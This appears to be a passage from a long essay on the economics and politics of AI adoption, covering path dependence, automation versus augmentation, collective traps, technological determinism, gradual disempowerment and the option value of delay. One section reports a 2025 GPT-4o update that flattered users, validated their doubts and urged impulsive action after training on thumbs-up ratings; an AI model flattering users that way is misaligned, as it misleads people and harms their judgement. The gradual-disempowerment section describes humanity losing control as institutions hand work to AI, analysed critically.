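A firm with a history of work on combustion engines was more likely to produce either kind of patent, but the effect on dirty patents was four times as large. The last two rows count patents held by other firms with inventors in the same countries. They show that a firm whose inventors worked among combustion specialists tended to do more combustion research itself.

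Aghion and colleagues' explanation is that a firm with better combustion engines sells more of them, so the next improvement earns money on more cars. But each further improvement to an already good engine adds less. In their model, the higher sales outweigh the smaller improvements if buyers are willing enough to switch between the two kinds of car.

But the direction of innovation could change. In the 1980s, firms filed about one clean patent for every ten dirty ones, and by 2005 they filed six for every ten. Aghion and colleagues simulated the years after 2005 and found that the stock of clean knowledge would overtake the dirty stock in 2020 if fuel prices rose permanently by 40%, but only well after 2030 if prices stayed the same.

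When Aghion and colleagues reran the simulation with each firm's accumulated knowledge held at its 2005 level, the same price increase had a much smaller effect. Path dependence had strengthened the policy's effect, because each clean invention made the next one more likely. They call path dependence a "double-edged sword". It favours the established technology until something shifts research towards an alternative, and then it speeds up the change.

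The study measures firms' past inventions rather than people's purchases, so it is stronger evidence about past research than about adoption. The fuel price comes closest to measuring adoption, because expensive fuel makes drivers want different cars. Firms may also find it easier to change direction in AI than in the car industry. A laboratory that has trained a language model for programmers can reuse most of it for doctors, whereas much of what a carmaker knows about combustion engines is useless for electric cars. The comparison with cars fits better if the alternative is AI that does not rely on large language models.

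### The Turing Trap

Some economists worry that AI development is heading towards replacing workers. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) distinguishes automation, in which AI does what people already do, from augmentation, in which it helps them do something new. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

Workers whose abilities AI augments can insist on a share of the gains because their employer still needs them. Workers whom AI can replace lose that bargaining power, and Brynjolfsson expects them to lose political influence as well. They would then be the least able to get a different kind of AI, even though they have the most reason to want one.

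Brynjolfsson thinks three groups favour automation more than they should. Researchers like to copy human abilities because a human has already shown that the task is possible. Managers find it simpler to hand an existing task to a machine than to reorganise a business around something new. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. If two firms each make a billion dollars of profit with AI, but only one employs a thousand people, the government collects much more tax from that firm and its staff.

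He also argues that augmentation eventually creates more value than automation. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their jobs, they would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pottery but no modern medicine. Most of the gain in living standards since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

Brynjolfsson concedes that it can be hard to tell AI that augments workers from AI that replaces them. An AI scribe augments a doctor who used to type her own notes, but it replaces the typist another doctor used to pay. The outcome depends on how a clinic uses the scribe as well as how the supplier designed it. Brynjolfsson therefore prefers broad measures, such as tax changes and support for training, to rules about particular technologies.

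He gives several reasons to expect too much automation but does not measure the excess. He acknowledges that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, mostly because machines made workers more productive. Yet managers surely wanted to cut labour costs then too. He replies that current technologies are different. That may be true, but it would also make history a weaker guide for his own argument.

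The political part of the trap is the least convincing. Brynjolfsson compares AI with free trade, whose winners broke their promise to compensate the losers. But in his account, the losers' anger helped bring in tariffs, so they evidently still had enough political power to change policy, even if tariffs did not give them what they needed.

### Steering AI towards workers

If markets produce too much automation, governments could try to change the incentives. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when this is worthwhile. In their model, an innovation is better for workers if it makes their labour more useful, if they receive a large share of the income from what they produce, and if it helps people on low incomes.

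In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with AI assistants that guide less-skilled workers through complicated tasks. He suggests taxing labour less, judging publicly funded research partly by its likely effect on jobs, and giving workers' representatives a say in which technologies companies choose.

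The case for steering depends on how well a country can help people in other ways. If the government could cheaply compensate everyone who lost income, it could let companies develop the most productive AI and then share out the proceeds. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering does more good where the social safety net is less efficient. But a government that is bad at paying benefits may also be bad at judging which AI will help workers.

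Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering first grow and then shrink, at which point the government should rely more on redistribution. Korinek suggests preparing for this with a small universal income that would grow with the economy's non-labour income. Steering would give the government time to set it up.

The car study gives some support to the idea that incentives can change what companies develop. Higher fuel prices clearly had this effect, but public research subsidies had no clear effect on clean patents. The subsidies did slightly increase patents on more efficient combustion engines, where most of the money went.

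AI is harder to steer through prices, however. A fuel tax makes combustion cars more expensive to drive, but not electric ones. There is no obvious equivalent for AI that replaces workers, because it runs on the same chips, and often the same model, as AI that helps them. A tax on computing power would raise the cost of both. Lower taxes on wages avoid this problem because they make it cheaper to keep a worker whatever AI the firm uses, but they cost the government a lot of revenue.

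### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Developers sometimes change their systems without any new law or tax. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

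Users' ratings were partly responsible. In this kind of training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had weakened the influence of its main score and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An answer that pleases someone in the moment can earn a thumbs-up even if it is bad advice.

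According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had some warning because some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company had not explicitly asked them to look for flattery. It had also run A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users. Users' good ratings in these tests persuaded OpenAI to release the update.

Users' quick ratings therefore helped to make the model flattering, and their complaints after longer use helped to get the update withdrawn. Afterwards OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them control more of ChatGPT's behaviour.

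The reversal was easy because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the earlier version. It also helped that the change was sudden and embarrassing. If a model became slightly more flattering with every update for three years, users might get used to it and never complain. The quick withdrawal is good evidence that a laboratory can undo one bad update, but little evidence about slower changes. The explanation of what went wrong also comes from OpenAI.

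### Goals that customers did not ask for

Laboratories also have their own aims. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it already had an automated "research intern", which, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Few hospitals, recruiters or banks have any use for a system that improves AI models, and OpenAI itself is the most eager to use one.

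The ambition to automate human work is also older than the market for chatbots, which gave laboratories millions of subscribers whose preferences they could follow. Brynjolfsson quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay, and who called for a focused effort to build it.

OpenAI also went against its customers' wishes when it withdrew GPT-4o. But a laboratory's own goals often overlap with its customers' demands. Programmers pay for AI that writes and tests code, and a laboratory that wants to automate its research needs a model with the same abilities. Better coding models are therefore poor evidence of who is directing development. If every outside customer stopped paying for coding tools, OpenAI would have less money to build an automated researcher but just as much reason to want one.

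## Does competition leave anyone free to refuse?

If OpenAI gave up its plan for an automated researcher, another laboratory would probably build one. Firms that use AI reason in a similar way. The recruiting director who thought a company without AI was "gonna die" was worried about what other companies would do. Such fears can be well founded even when adoption leaves everyone worse off. In this situation, called a collective trap, each party gains by adopting, given what the others do, although most would prefer that nobody adopted.

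### Two rival firms

Suppose two firms share a market, and each has to decide whether to adopt an AI system. The table gives one firm's profit for each combination of their decisions. The other firm faces the same numbers.

| | Rival refuses | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm refuses** | 10 | 6 |
| **Firm adopts** | 12 | 8 |

A firm earns 12 instead of 10 by adopting AI if its rival refuses, and 8 instead of 6 if its rival adopts too. Both firms therefore adopt and earn 8 each, though they would have earned 10 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one among workers who stop checking what AI writes for them.

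The system might write advertisements. It costs 2 to run and wins customers worth 4 from a rival that doesn't have it. If both firms buy it, each keeps its old customers and is 2 worse off.

Real productivity gains can remove the trap. If the system also saves each firm 3 in other costs, both still adopt, but each now earns 11, more than it did before adopting. In this example, any saving above 2 leaves both better off.

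Repeated dealings can also remove the pressure to adopt. Suppose the firms compete every year, and each refuses until the other adopts, then adopts for good. A firm that adopts first gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so refusing is the better choice for any firm that values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But this depends on each firm noticing when the other adopts. If that takes two years, next year's profit must count for at least 71% as much as this year's. A rival's use of AI is often hard to see from outside, and even a firm's own managers may not know about all the AI it uses.

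The firms could also sign an enforceable agreement, and any penalty above 2 for breaking it would make refusing the better choice. A law can have the same effect, as California's No Robo Bosses Act does for automated firing. A California firm can gain an advantage over another by breaking the rule only if it isn't caught, but a competitor in Nevada doesn't have to follow the rule.

An agreement may come too late if staff have forgotten how to work without AI. If going back together would then earn each firm only 7, both would rather keep the system and earn 8.

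If the two firms used AI to cut prices, some of their lost profit would go to their customers. An agreement to refuse AI would then protect the firms at their customers' expense, which is one reason competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

A firm can still refuse on its own and earn 6. If it needs 5 to stay in business, it can keep refusing indefinitely, but if it needs 7, it has to adopt or close. How free a firm is to refuse therefore depends on how much profit it can afford to lose.

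So far, many firms would probably lose little by refusing AI, since only a minority in the McKinsey survey had seen it add to profit. But a firm that believes it will fall behind has the same reason to adopt as one that really would. Its rivals may take its decision as a sign that they should adopt too, so fear alone could trap firms into adopting.

Job applications look more like the game in the table. An applicant who uses AI can apply for more jobs than one who doesn't. Once everybody does it, nobody has a better chance than before, and recruiters have far more to read. The number of people who use AI doesn't show whether applicants would be happier if nobody used it.

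### The price of leaving TikTok

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences through an experiment on how American college students valued TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. More than 1,000 students took part, according to a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

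The researchers asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They also asked what students would pay, or want to be paid, for all the participating students at their university, including themselves, to give up their accounts.

In a 2023 working paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, the average user wanted about $59 to leave TikTok on their own, but would have paid about $28 for everyone to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

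These figures put the three situations in the same order as in the game. If a month in which nobody has TikTok counts as zero, then a month in which everyone has it is worth −$28 to the average user, and a month as the only one without it is worth −$87, because leaving alone costs another $59. The average student therefore used TikTok and would have been much worse off giving it up alone, but would still have preferred that nobody had it.

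Economists usually measure a product's value by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By this measure, both platforms made students better off. But part of the $59 compensates students for being left out, a harm they would not suffer if TikTok did not exist. When Bursztyn and colleagues accounted for this harm to non-users, the estimated benefit of both platforms became negative.

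A lack of self-control doesn't explain the gap. Students who wanted help to stop scrolling could have been paid to leave on their own, but they asked for a lot of money and were willing to pay only when the others left too.

Wide use of a product is therefore poor evidence that its users are glad it exists. Almost all the students in the experiment who used social media would have paid for access as things stood, according to a Brookings policy brief (2026). Anyone who counted only users, or even paying users, would have concluded that the students approved.

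### Would the same be true of AI?

The result may not carry over to AI, because a lot of AI use doesn't affect people who don't use it. A student without Instagram misses parties that classmates arrange there, but a doctor who types her own notes loses nothing when a colleague gets an AI scribe, unless the clinic starts to expect everyone to see more patients. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form probably benefits whether or not other people use one.

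The comparison with TikTok is closer where people compete for something that AI doesn't make more plentiful, such as a job, a place at university or a customer's attention. Bursztyn and colleagues also mention luxury brands, because not owning them can mark a person as having low status. Not using AI may similarly count against an employee whose manager rewards its use. But AI might do enough good elsewhere in that employee's life to make up for this, and a firm that adopts AI may be able to lower its prices, whereas TikTok is already free.

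The students were also giving up an app for four weeks, so we can infer little about what they would want over several years. They were young, and their social lives depended on these platforms more than most people's do.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on AI. The mathematical models of delegation and skill loss show how people could all end up relying on AI that leaves them worse off, but their numbers are illustrative. An experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could ask the applicants for a particular job how much they would need to be paid to write their applications without AI, and how much they would pay for a rule that stopped all of them from using it. If applicants would also need to be paid to accept the rule, there would be no trap, even if many of them complained about AI.

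### Is the course of technology already fixed?

Some people think that even an agreement among everyone would achieve little. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend technological determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives lead humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides, and that people can delay a technology but can't avoid it. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

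Barnett and colleagues first argue that inventors find technologies when the necessary earlier ones are in place. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies after more than 10,000 years apart.

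They also argue that governments can hold back a technology only if something else does the job nearly as well. The United States could restrict nuclear power because it had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years.

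Finally, they argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that helps them. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that any country that refused such machines would fall far behind, so the only real choice is whether to build them now or wait for someone else to do it.

The examples of simultaneous invention are good evidence that no single inventor matters very much. People would still have had telephones without Bell. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that stops working on AI agents probably won't prevent them. But this reasoning applies only when one party refuses and the others carry on. Bell and Gray were competing for the same patent in the same market, and nobody was trying to stop them both, so we can learn little from their case about what happens when all the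 parties refuse together or a government forbids a technology. The examples also come only from technologies that people did develop, since an invention that nobody pursued has no simultaneous inventors.

Barnett and colleagues also have something to gain if readers agree with them. They welcome full automation for the medical cures and material abundance they expect from it, and they end their essay by inviting readers to apply for a job at Mechanize. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but the invitation is odd if, as they argue, full automation will happen anyway.

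### Unused wheels and subsidised sunlight

Drago's *Technocalvinism* attacks the argument point by point. The title compares the argument to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided before anyone's birth who would go to heaven. Drago also has a business interest, because his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to keep people economically useful.

Drago's best historical example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilisations developed independently. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed the carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He may be right, but a determinist could answer that wheels were less useful on mountain paths, in which case incentives would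 also explain why the Incas didn't use them.

Drago sees that kind of answer as the main weakness of the theory. Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once they are possible, but later limit the claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. They can then say that any technology people developed early had decisive advantages and any technology people never developed lacked them, so no example could count against the theory. This is a fair complaint, though the theory could be tested if its defenders named the technologies with decisive advantages beforehand. They have done so for AI that replaces workers, so they could turn out to be wrong in that case.

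Drago's evidence from energy is better. Solar power once cost far more than coal power. Governments subsidised it because of climate change, production grew, and costs fell until solar could compete. He calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up a safer technology so that it is ready before a more harmful one takes over. He exaggerates when he writes that renewables produce close to half of all electricity, since the worldwide share in 2025 was about a third. That is still a large change in an industry whose incentives had favoured fossil fuels for more than a century.

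Solar power replaced coal only because its electricity is just as useful, so the example doesn't settle the argument about AI. Drago hopes for something similar in AI, with tools that help people so well that firms have little reason to replace them. He thinks such tools could improve faster because they have more individual customers to learn from. He also thinks the time to build them is limited, because people who have lost their jobs to AI will have less money to spend on them. Barnett and colleagues dispute that such tools can compete with full automation, and Drago admits he can't guarantee it.

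### Armies and economies

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued more carefully in 2015 that everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time, but economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale. The pressure to adopt a useful technology comes from rivals rather than from the technology itself, because a society that refuses it grows poorer or weaker than they do, and eventually it copies them or they overpower it.

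From the 1630s Japan's rulers kept out most foreign trade, and they were able to do so for over two hundred years. In 1853 American warships sailed into Edo Bay, and within a few decades Japan had railways, steelworks and a modern navy. A historian looking only at 1750 would conclude that Japan was free to refuse Western technology, but one looking at the whole period from 1600 to 1900 might disagree.

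Some statistical evidence supports this view. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that governments speed up adoption because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. In about two centuries of data, they found that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more states, so that each had more rivals to worry about. But this evidence is only about speed, and a government that hurries to adopt because of its rivals may still have some choice over what it adopts.

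Competition also works more slowly when losing isn't fatal. A kingdom that fell behind in the Middle Ages risked conquest, but a country that falls behind today is more likely to become relatively poor. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described technological determinist, points out that the Amish still exist. These American religious communities have refused cars and much other technology for generations. But they don't have to defend themselves, because the United States defends them with an army that adopts most new technology. Refusing is much easier for a small group inside a powerful country than for the country itself.

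### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use competitive pressure to explain how humanity might lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because they can't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do most of this work better and more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests.

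Competition pushes firms and governments to rely more on AI at each step. A firm that checks every AI decision will be slower than one that doesn't. A government that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind one that hands more of this work to AI. Expectations alone can start the process. If young people expect AI to do a job, fewer of them will train for it, and employers will then have a stronger reason to use AI.

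Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live off oil. Such a government depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. A government that got its money from AI companies might behave the same way. People could still vote, but strikes and protests would lose much of their force, because the state could manage without people's labour and might use AI to put down unrest before it spread.

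This makes the trap worse than the one between the two firms, because each round of adoption weakens the people who might want to get out. One remedy, the universal income that Korinek suggests, would protect people who lose their wages but make them dependent on the government that pays it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would solve an economic problem by trusting the state more, just as the state had less reason to listen to them.

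They expect a country that refuses on its own to achieve little. The most powerful economies might then be the ones where people have the least influence. They therefore see limits on AI mainly as a way to buy time, and say success would depend on international coordination. They quote a 2024 paper by MacInnes and others, which claims that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

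However, they are not determinists in the way Barnett and colleagues are. They think people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. Their argument also depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly every kind of mental work, and it describes incentives without estimating their strength. Competition favours firms that use less human oversight only where nobody makes them pay for their mistakes, so firms in some fields have an incentive to keep that oversight. A hospital that let AI treat patients unsupervised would save on salaries, but it might pay much more in damages, and in California it would break the law.

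### Opposition

People who stand to lose their jobs or influence usually object before they have lost everything. The union at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia got the lost jobs back within weeks, though the bank's AI plainly couldn't do the work. Supporters of California's limits on automated firing kept pushing for them after a veto. A scenario in which institutions steadily hand power to AI can miss this resistance and make everyone seem passive.

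Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and votes, but mostly as things that AI would weaken. Much depends on whether people suffer losses before they lose these means of resisting. If AI takes over work bit by bit, then for years many people will have already lost something but still have votes, savings and jobs that employers need them to do. They would be most dangerous then to a government that ignored them. If AI takes over very quickly, they may not have time to organise.

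Opposition doesn't always slow adoption, though. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a serious political conflict over how the military may use AI, and by the end the Pentagon was using more AI, from more companies. During war or rivalry, a government can also silence opponents at home by accusing them of helping the enemy.

### Human cloning and nuclear weapons

Human cloning is the usual example of a technology that people could have developed and didn't. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. Many countries have banned cloning babies, and there is no confirmed case of it, even though the United States has no federal ban.

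Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like an exception, but they think we can learn little from it. A cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up, so a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. Their answer is reasonable, and cloning also disgusts most people, meets no obvious market demand and produces a child who would be hard to hide. AI is different in each of these respects, so the cloning ban is weak evidence that anyone could stop AI, though it is better evidence against the broad claim that humanity always develops whatever it can.

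Barnett and colleagues count nuclear weapons as a failure of control. Yet only nine countries have them. Several dozen others have the wealth and expertise to build them but haven't, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Treaties, alliances and threats had a large effect on who has the bomb, though they did not prevent it from existing. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

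The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. The treaty had no system of inspections, so each government had to trust the others to comply. The two-firm game has the same weakness, because refusing together works only if each firm can see what the other is doing.

### Whether, when, how and for whom

Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates whether a technology arrives from when it arrives, what form it takes and who controls it. Determinists have the best case when they argue that a technology will arrive. By 2020, chips were powerful enough, the research was public and several rich companies were interested, so somebody would surely have built a model like GPT-4 before long.

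The date is less certain. Drago argues that AI advanced early because of particular choices, such as Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and donors' decision to fund OpenAI when it was a non-profit. He believes these choices brought general AI decades closer. Decades seems too much, given how many others were working on similar ideas, but a few years is plausible.

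A few years can matter a lot, as with the AI systems that may permanently escape the EU's postponed duties. Doctors with five more years of practice without AI could also find it easier to notice its mistakes. The essay *Water Above the Ocean* uses the end of the British Empire to show that pace matters even when the outcome is inevitable. It argues that America, India, Canada and Australia were all bound to become independent eventually, but India's independence in 1947 displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, while Canada's and Australia's came slowly and peacefully.

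Competition leaves even more room to choose what form a technology takes and who controls it. It may push hospitals to use AI for their notes, but it doesn't determine whether they rent an AI scribe from Epic or run an open-weight model on their own computers, or whether doctors use the time saved to see more patients or to talk longer with each one. A law or a contract can change these things without anyone giving up AI. These choices are also easier to make than outright refusal, because a hospital that makes them still gets most of the benefit and doesn't fall far behind.

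Choosing when to adopt a system is harder, because waiting also harms people. The same essay supports self-driving cars because they could save millions of lives, and counts the people who would die on the roads if drivers' unions delayed them.

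## Should adoption wait if it may be hard to undo?

Delaying self-driving cars may lead to more road deaths, but it also gives a country time to find faults before it depends on the cars. Economists weigh these effects with an idea from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which examines when a society should develop wilderness if it can't restore the land afterwards but may later learn how much it was worth.

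### The value of keeping an option open

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that would bring a benefit of 2 this year. Its later effects have a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and the hospital will know which by next year.

If the hospital cannot undo adoption, it should wait. Adopting now is worth 2 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 4. If it waits, it gives up the 2 but adopts only if the effects turn out to be good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

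If the hospital can drop the system at no cost, it can take the 2 and still avoid the loss. Adopting now is then worth 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8, so waiting would be a mistake.

Both calculations assume that the hospital learns the system's effects whether or not it uses the system, perhaps from published research. If it can learn only by using the system, a hospital that waits will know no more next year than it does today. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and adopting now is better even if the hospital can't undo the decision.

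| | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Time reveals the effects, adoption is irreversible** | 4 | 6 |
| **Time reveals the effects, adoption is reversible** | 8 | 6 |
| **Only use reveals the effects, adoption is irreversible** | 4 | 2 |
| **Only use reveals the effects, adoption is reversible** | 8 | 2 |

Economists use "quasi-option value" to mean the value of being able to learn before making an irreversible decision. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calculates it as the value of waiting when time reveals the effects minus the value of waiting when it doesn't, which here is 6 − 2 = 4. A hospital that overlooked the chance to learn would compare the value of adopting now (4) with the value of waiting without learning (2), and adopt too early.

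Arrow and Fisher did not rule out irreversible decisions. In the example, the hospital gives up a benefit of 2 by waiting and avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. If this year's benefit were more than 4, the hospital should adopt at once.

Most AI adoption can be undone with some effort. If the hospital had an even chance of being able to drop the system, adopting and waiting would be equally good. If it could always drop the system at some loss, adopting now would be better as long as that loss was below 5. The Pentagon's seven months of work to remove Claude was a loss of this kind.

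### When time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which could be mass unemployment, damage to democracy or something worse. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back. People learn about the danger just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few sectors have switched.

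A sector should switch when:

gain from using the new technology now > μ × λ × η × L

- **μ** is the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet.
- **λ** is the rate at which it would arrive.
- **η** is the probability that the sector could not switch back.
- **L** is what society would lose over all later years if the sector were stuck.

This extends the hospital's comparison of 2 with 0.4 × 10 over many years. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and others should follow as μ falls. The best path is therefore gradual and usually speeds up as people become more confident.

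Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a disaster has an initial probability of 20% and would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that had switched would be stuck with the new technology and suffer damage of one to five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher.

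A better technology can take longer to adopt because it also does more damage when people misuse it. But faster growth does not delay the start of adoption. Under the paper's formula, the first sectors switch after about 9 years in the faster case and 18 in the slower one. If the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption instead of slowing it.

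These waits are long partly because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so there is nothing to lose by waiting at first. Firms that already save money with AI would have reason to start much sooner. The numbers are also very uncertain, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge, and they add that faster adoption could be right if regulation prevented misuse.

Their argument that private firms adopt too quickly is more robust. A firm considers only the damage to itself, so it adopts AI sooner than society would want. Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy, so the company might adopt it early.

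A tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage its firms ignore, would fix both problems, but the government would need detailed knowledge of every sector. A single tax rate for all sectors could slow adoption but not change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that governments could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They see support for this in the EU's stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI. But the EU's exemption for older systems fits their argument badly, because it rewards firms for adopting early where waiting is most valuable.

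### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning from what he calls "lab learning", which happens without adoption, to learning by doing. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so discovery is certain if everyone adopts.

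Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 3 per period if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Gans's model then gives these best levels of adoption in the first period:

| Probability that AI is harmful | No chance to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 36% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
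| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the chance that AI is harmful is 40%, adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3). But there is a 60% chance that AI is harmless and brings another 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.54 in advance. Society stops using AI if it turns out to be harmful, so the chance to learn is worth more than the early loss.

If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and pessimists more willing to adopt. At 25%, society should hold back a little to limit damage it might be unable to undo. At 36%, it should adopt some AI to find out whether more would be safe, although it would adopt none if it could not learn.

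Gans concludes that governments should not assume delay is the cautious choice. He argues that they should also prepare to respond to harm, for example by investing in cybersecurity and education, and fund research into kinds of AI that the market neglects. Otherwise, they may have no alternative when they discover that the dominant kind is harmful. He compares this to nuclear power, where military priorities influenced which type of reactor the industry developed.

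Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. That is plausible, but wider use doesn't always reveal harm sooner. Doctors may take years to lose a skill, however many clinics use AI. In that case, rapid adoption mainly increases the number of doctors affected. The regulator in Gans's paper also stops harmful AI as soon as it learns of the harm, if it can, whereas a real regulator may face companies and voters who want to keep the AI.

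*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends this work to a company that learns both by expanding a technology and by waiting, and that cannot undo the expansion. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares too little about harm to others or stands to gain too much from success.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may expand by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. This policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. If the company sees signs of danger, it can stay below the cap, and its caution leaves society no worse off. Among policies with that guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. But the regulator must work out the right cap from its own beliefs about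 the danger, and it must be able to measure how widely a company's AI is used.

### What does delay cost?

How much people lose by waiting varies widely between AI systems. A doctor who waits a year for an AI scribe might lose about 16 minutes a day. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the share of examinations in which inexperienced doctors found polyps was 7.6 percentage points higher with AI than before it. If AI caused the whole difference, a clinic where such doctors do 1,000 examinations a year would find polyps in 76 fewer of them by waiting a year, and some of the missed polyps could become cancer.

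A firm that waits may also permanently lose customers to rivals that adopt first. Suppose its numbers are the same as the hospital's, except that this loss cuts the later gain from 10 to 6. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, less than the 4 it would gain by adopting now, so the firm should adopt now even if it can't undo the decision.

Waiting can also help, because late adopters learn from others' mistakes. If a system's effects become clear only through use, a hospital that lets a neighbour adopt first gets 6 instead of 4. But if every hospital waits for another to go first, nobody learns anything and each gets 2. This is a good reason for a government to pay a few hospitals to try a system and publish the results.

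Pausing AI development raises a similar timing problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when a developer should stop to do extra safety research. Stronger models might make the research more productive, but postponing it leaves people less protected in the meantime. In the paper's model, postponing is worthwhile only if the research both becomes more productive and would have produced findings that went out of date if done earlier.

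### Small trials

A trial gives up part of the benefit in exchange for information. Suppose the hospital uses the system in a tenth of its clinics for a year, learns its effects, and can then withdraw it. The trial is worth 0.2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.2, which is more than irreversible adoption everywhere (4) or waiting (6, or 2 if only use reveals the effects). If the hospital can easily undo adoption, adopting everywhere is still best (8).

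Even a trial that may reveal nothing is better than irreversible adoption everywhere, as long as it has more than a 45% chance of revealing the effects. This assumes that the hospital adopts based on the original odds if the trial reveals nothing. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development.

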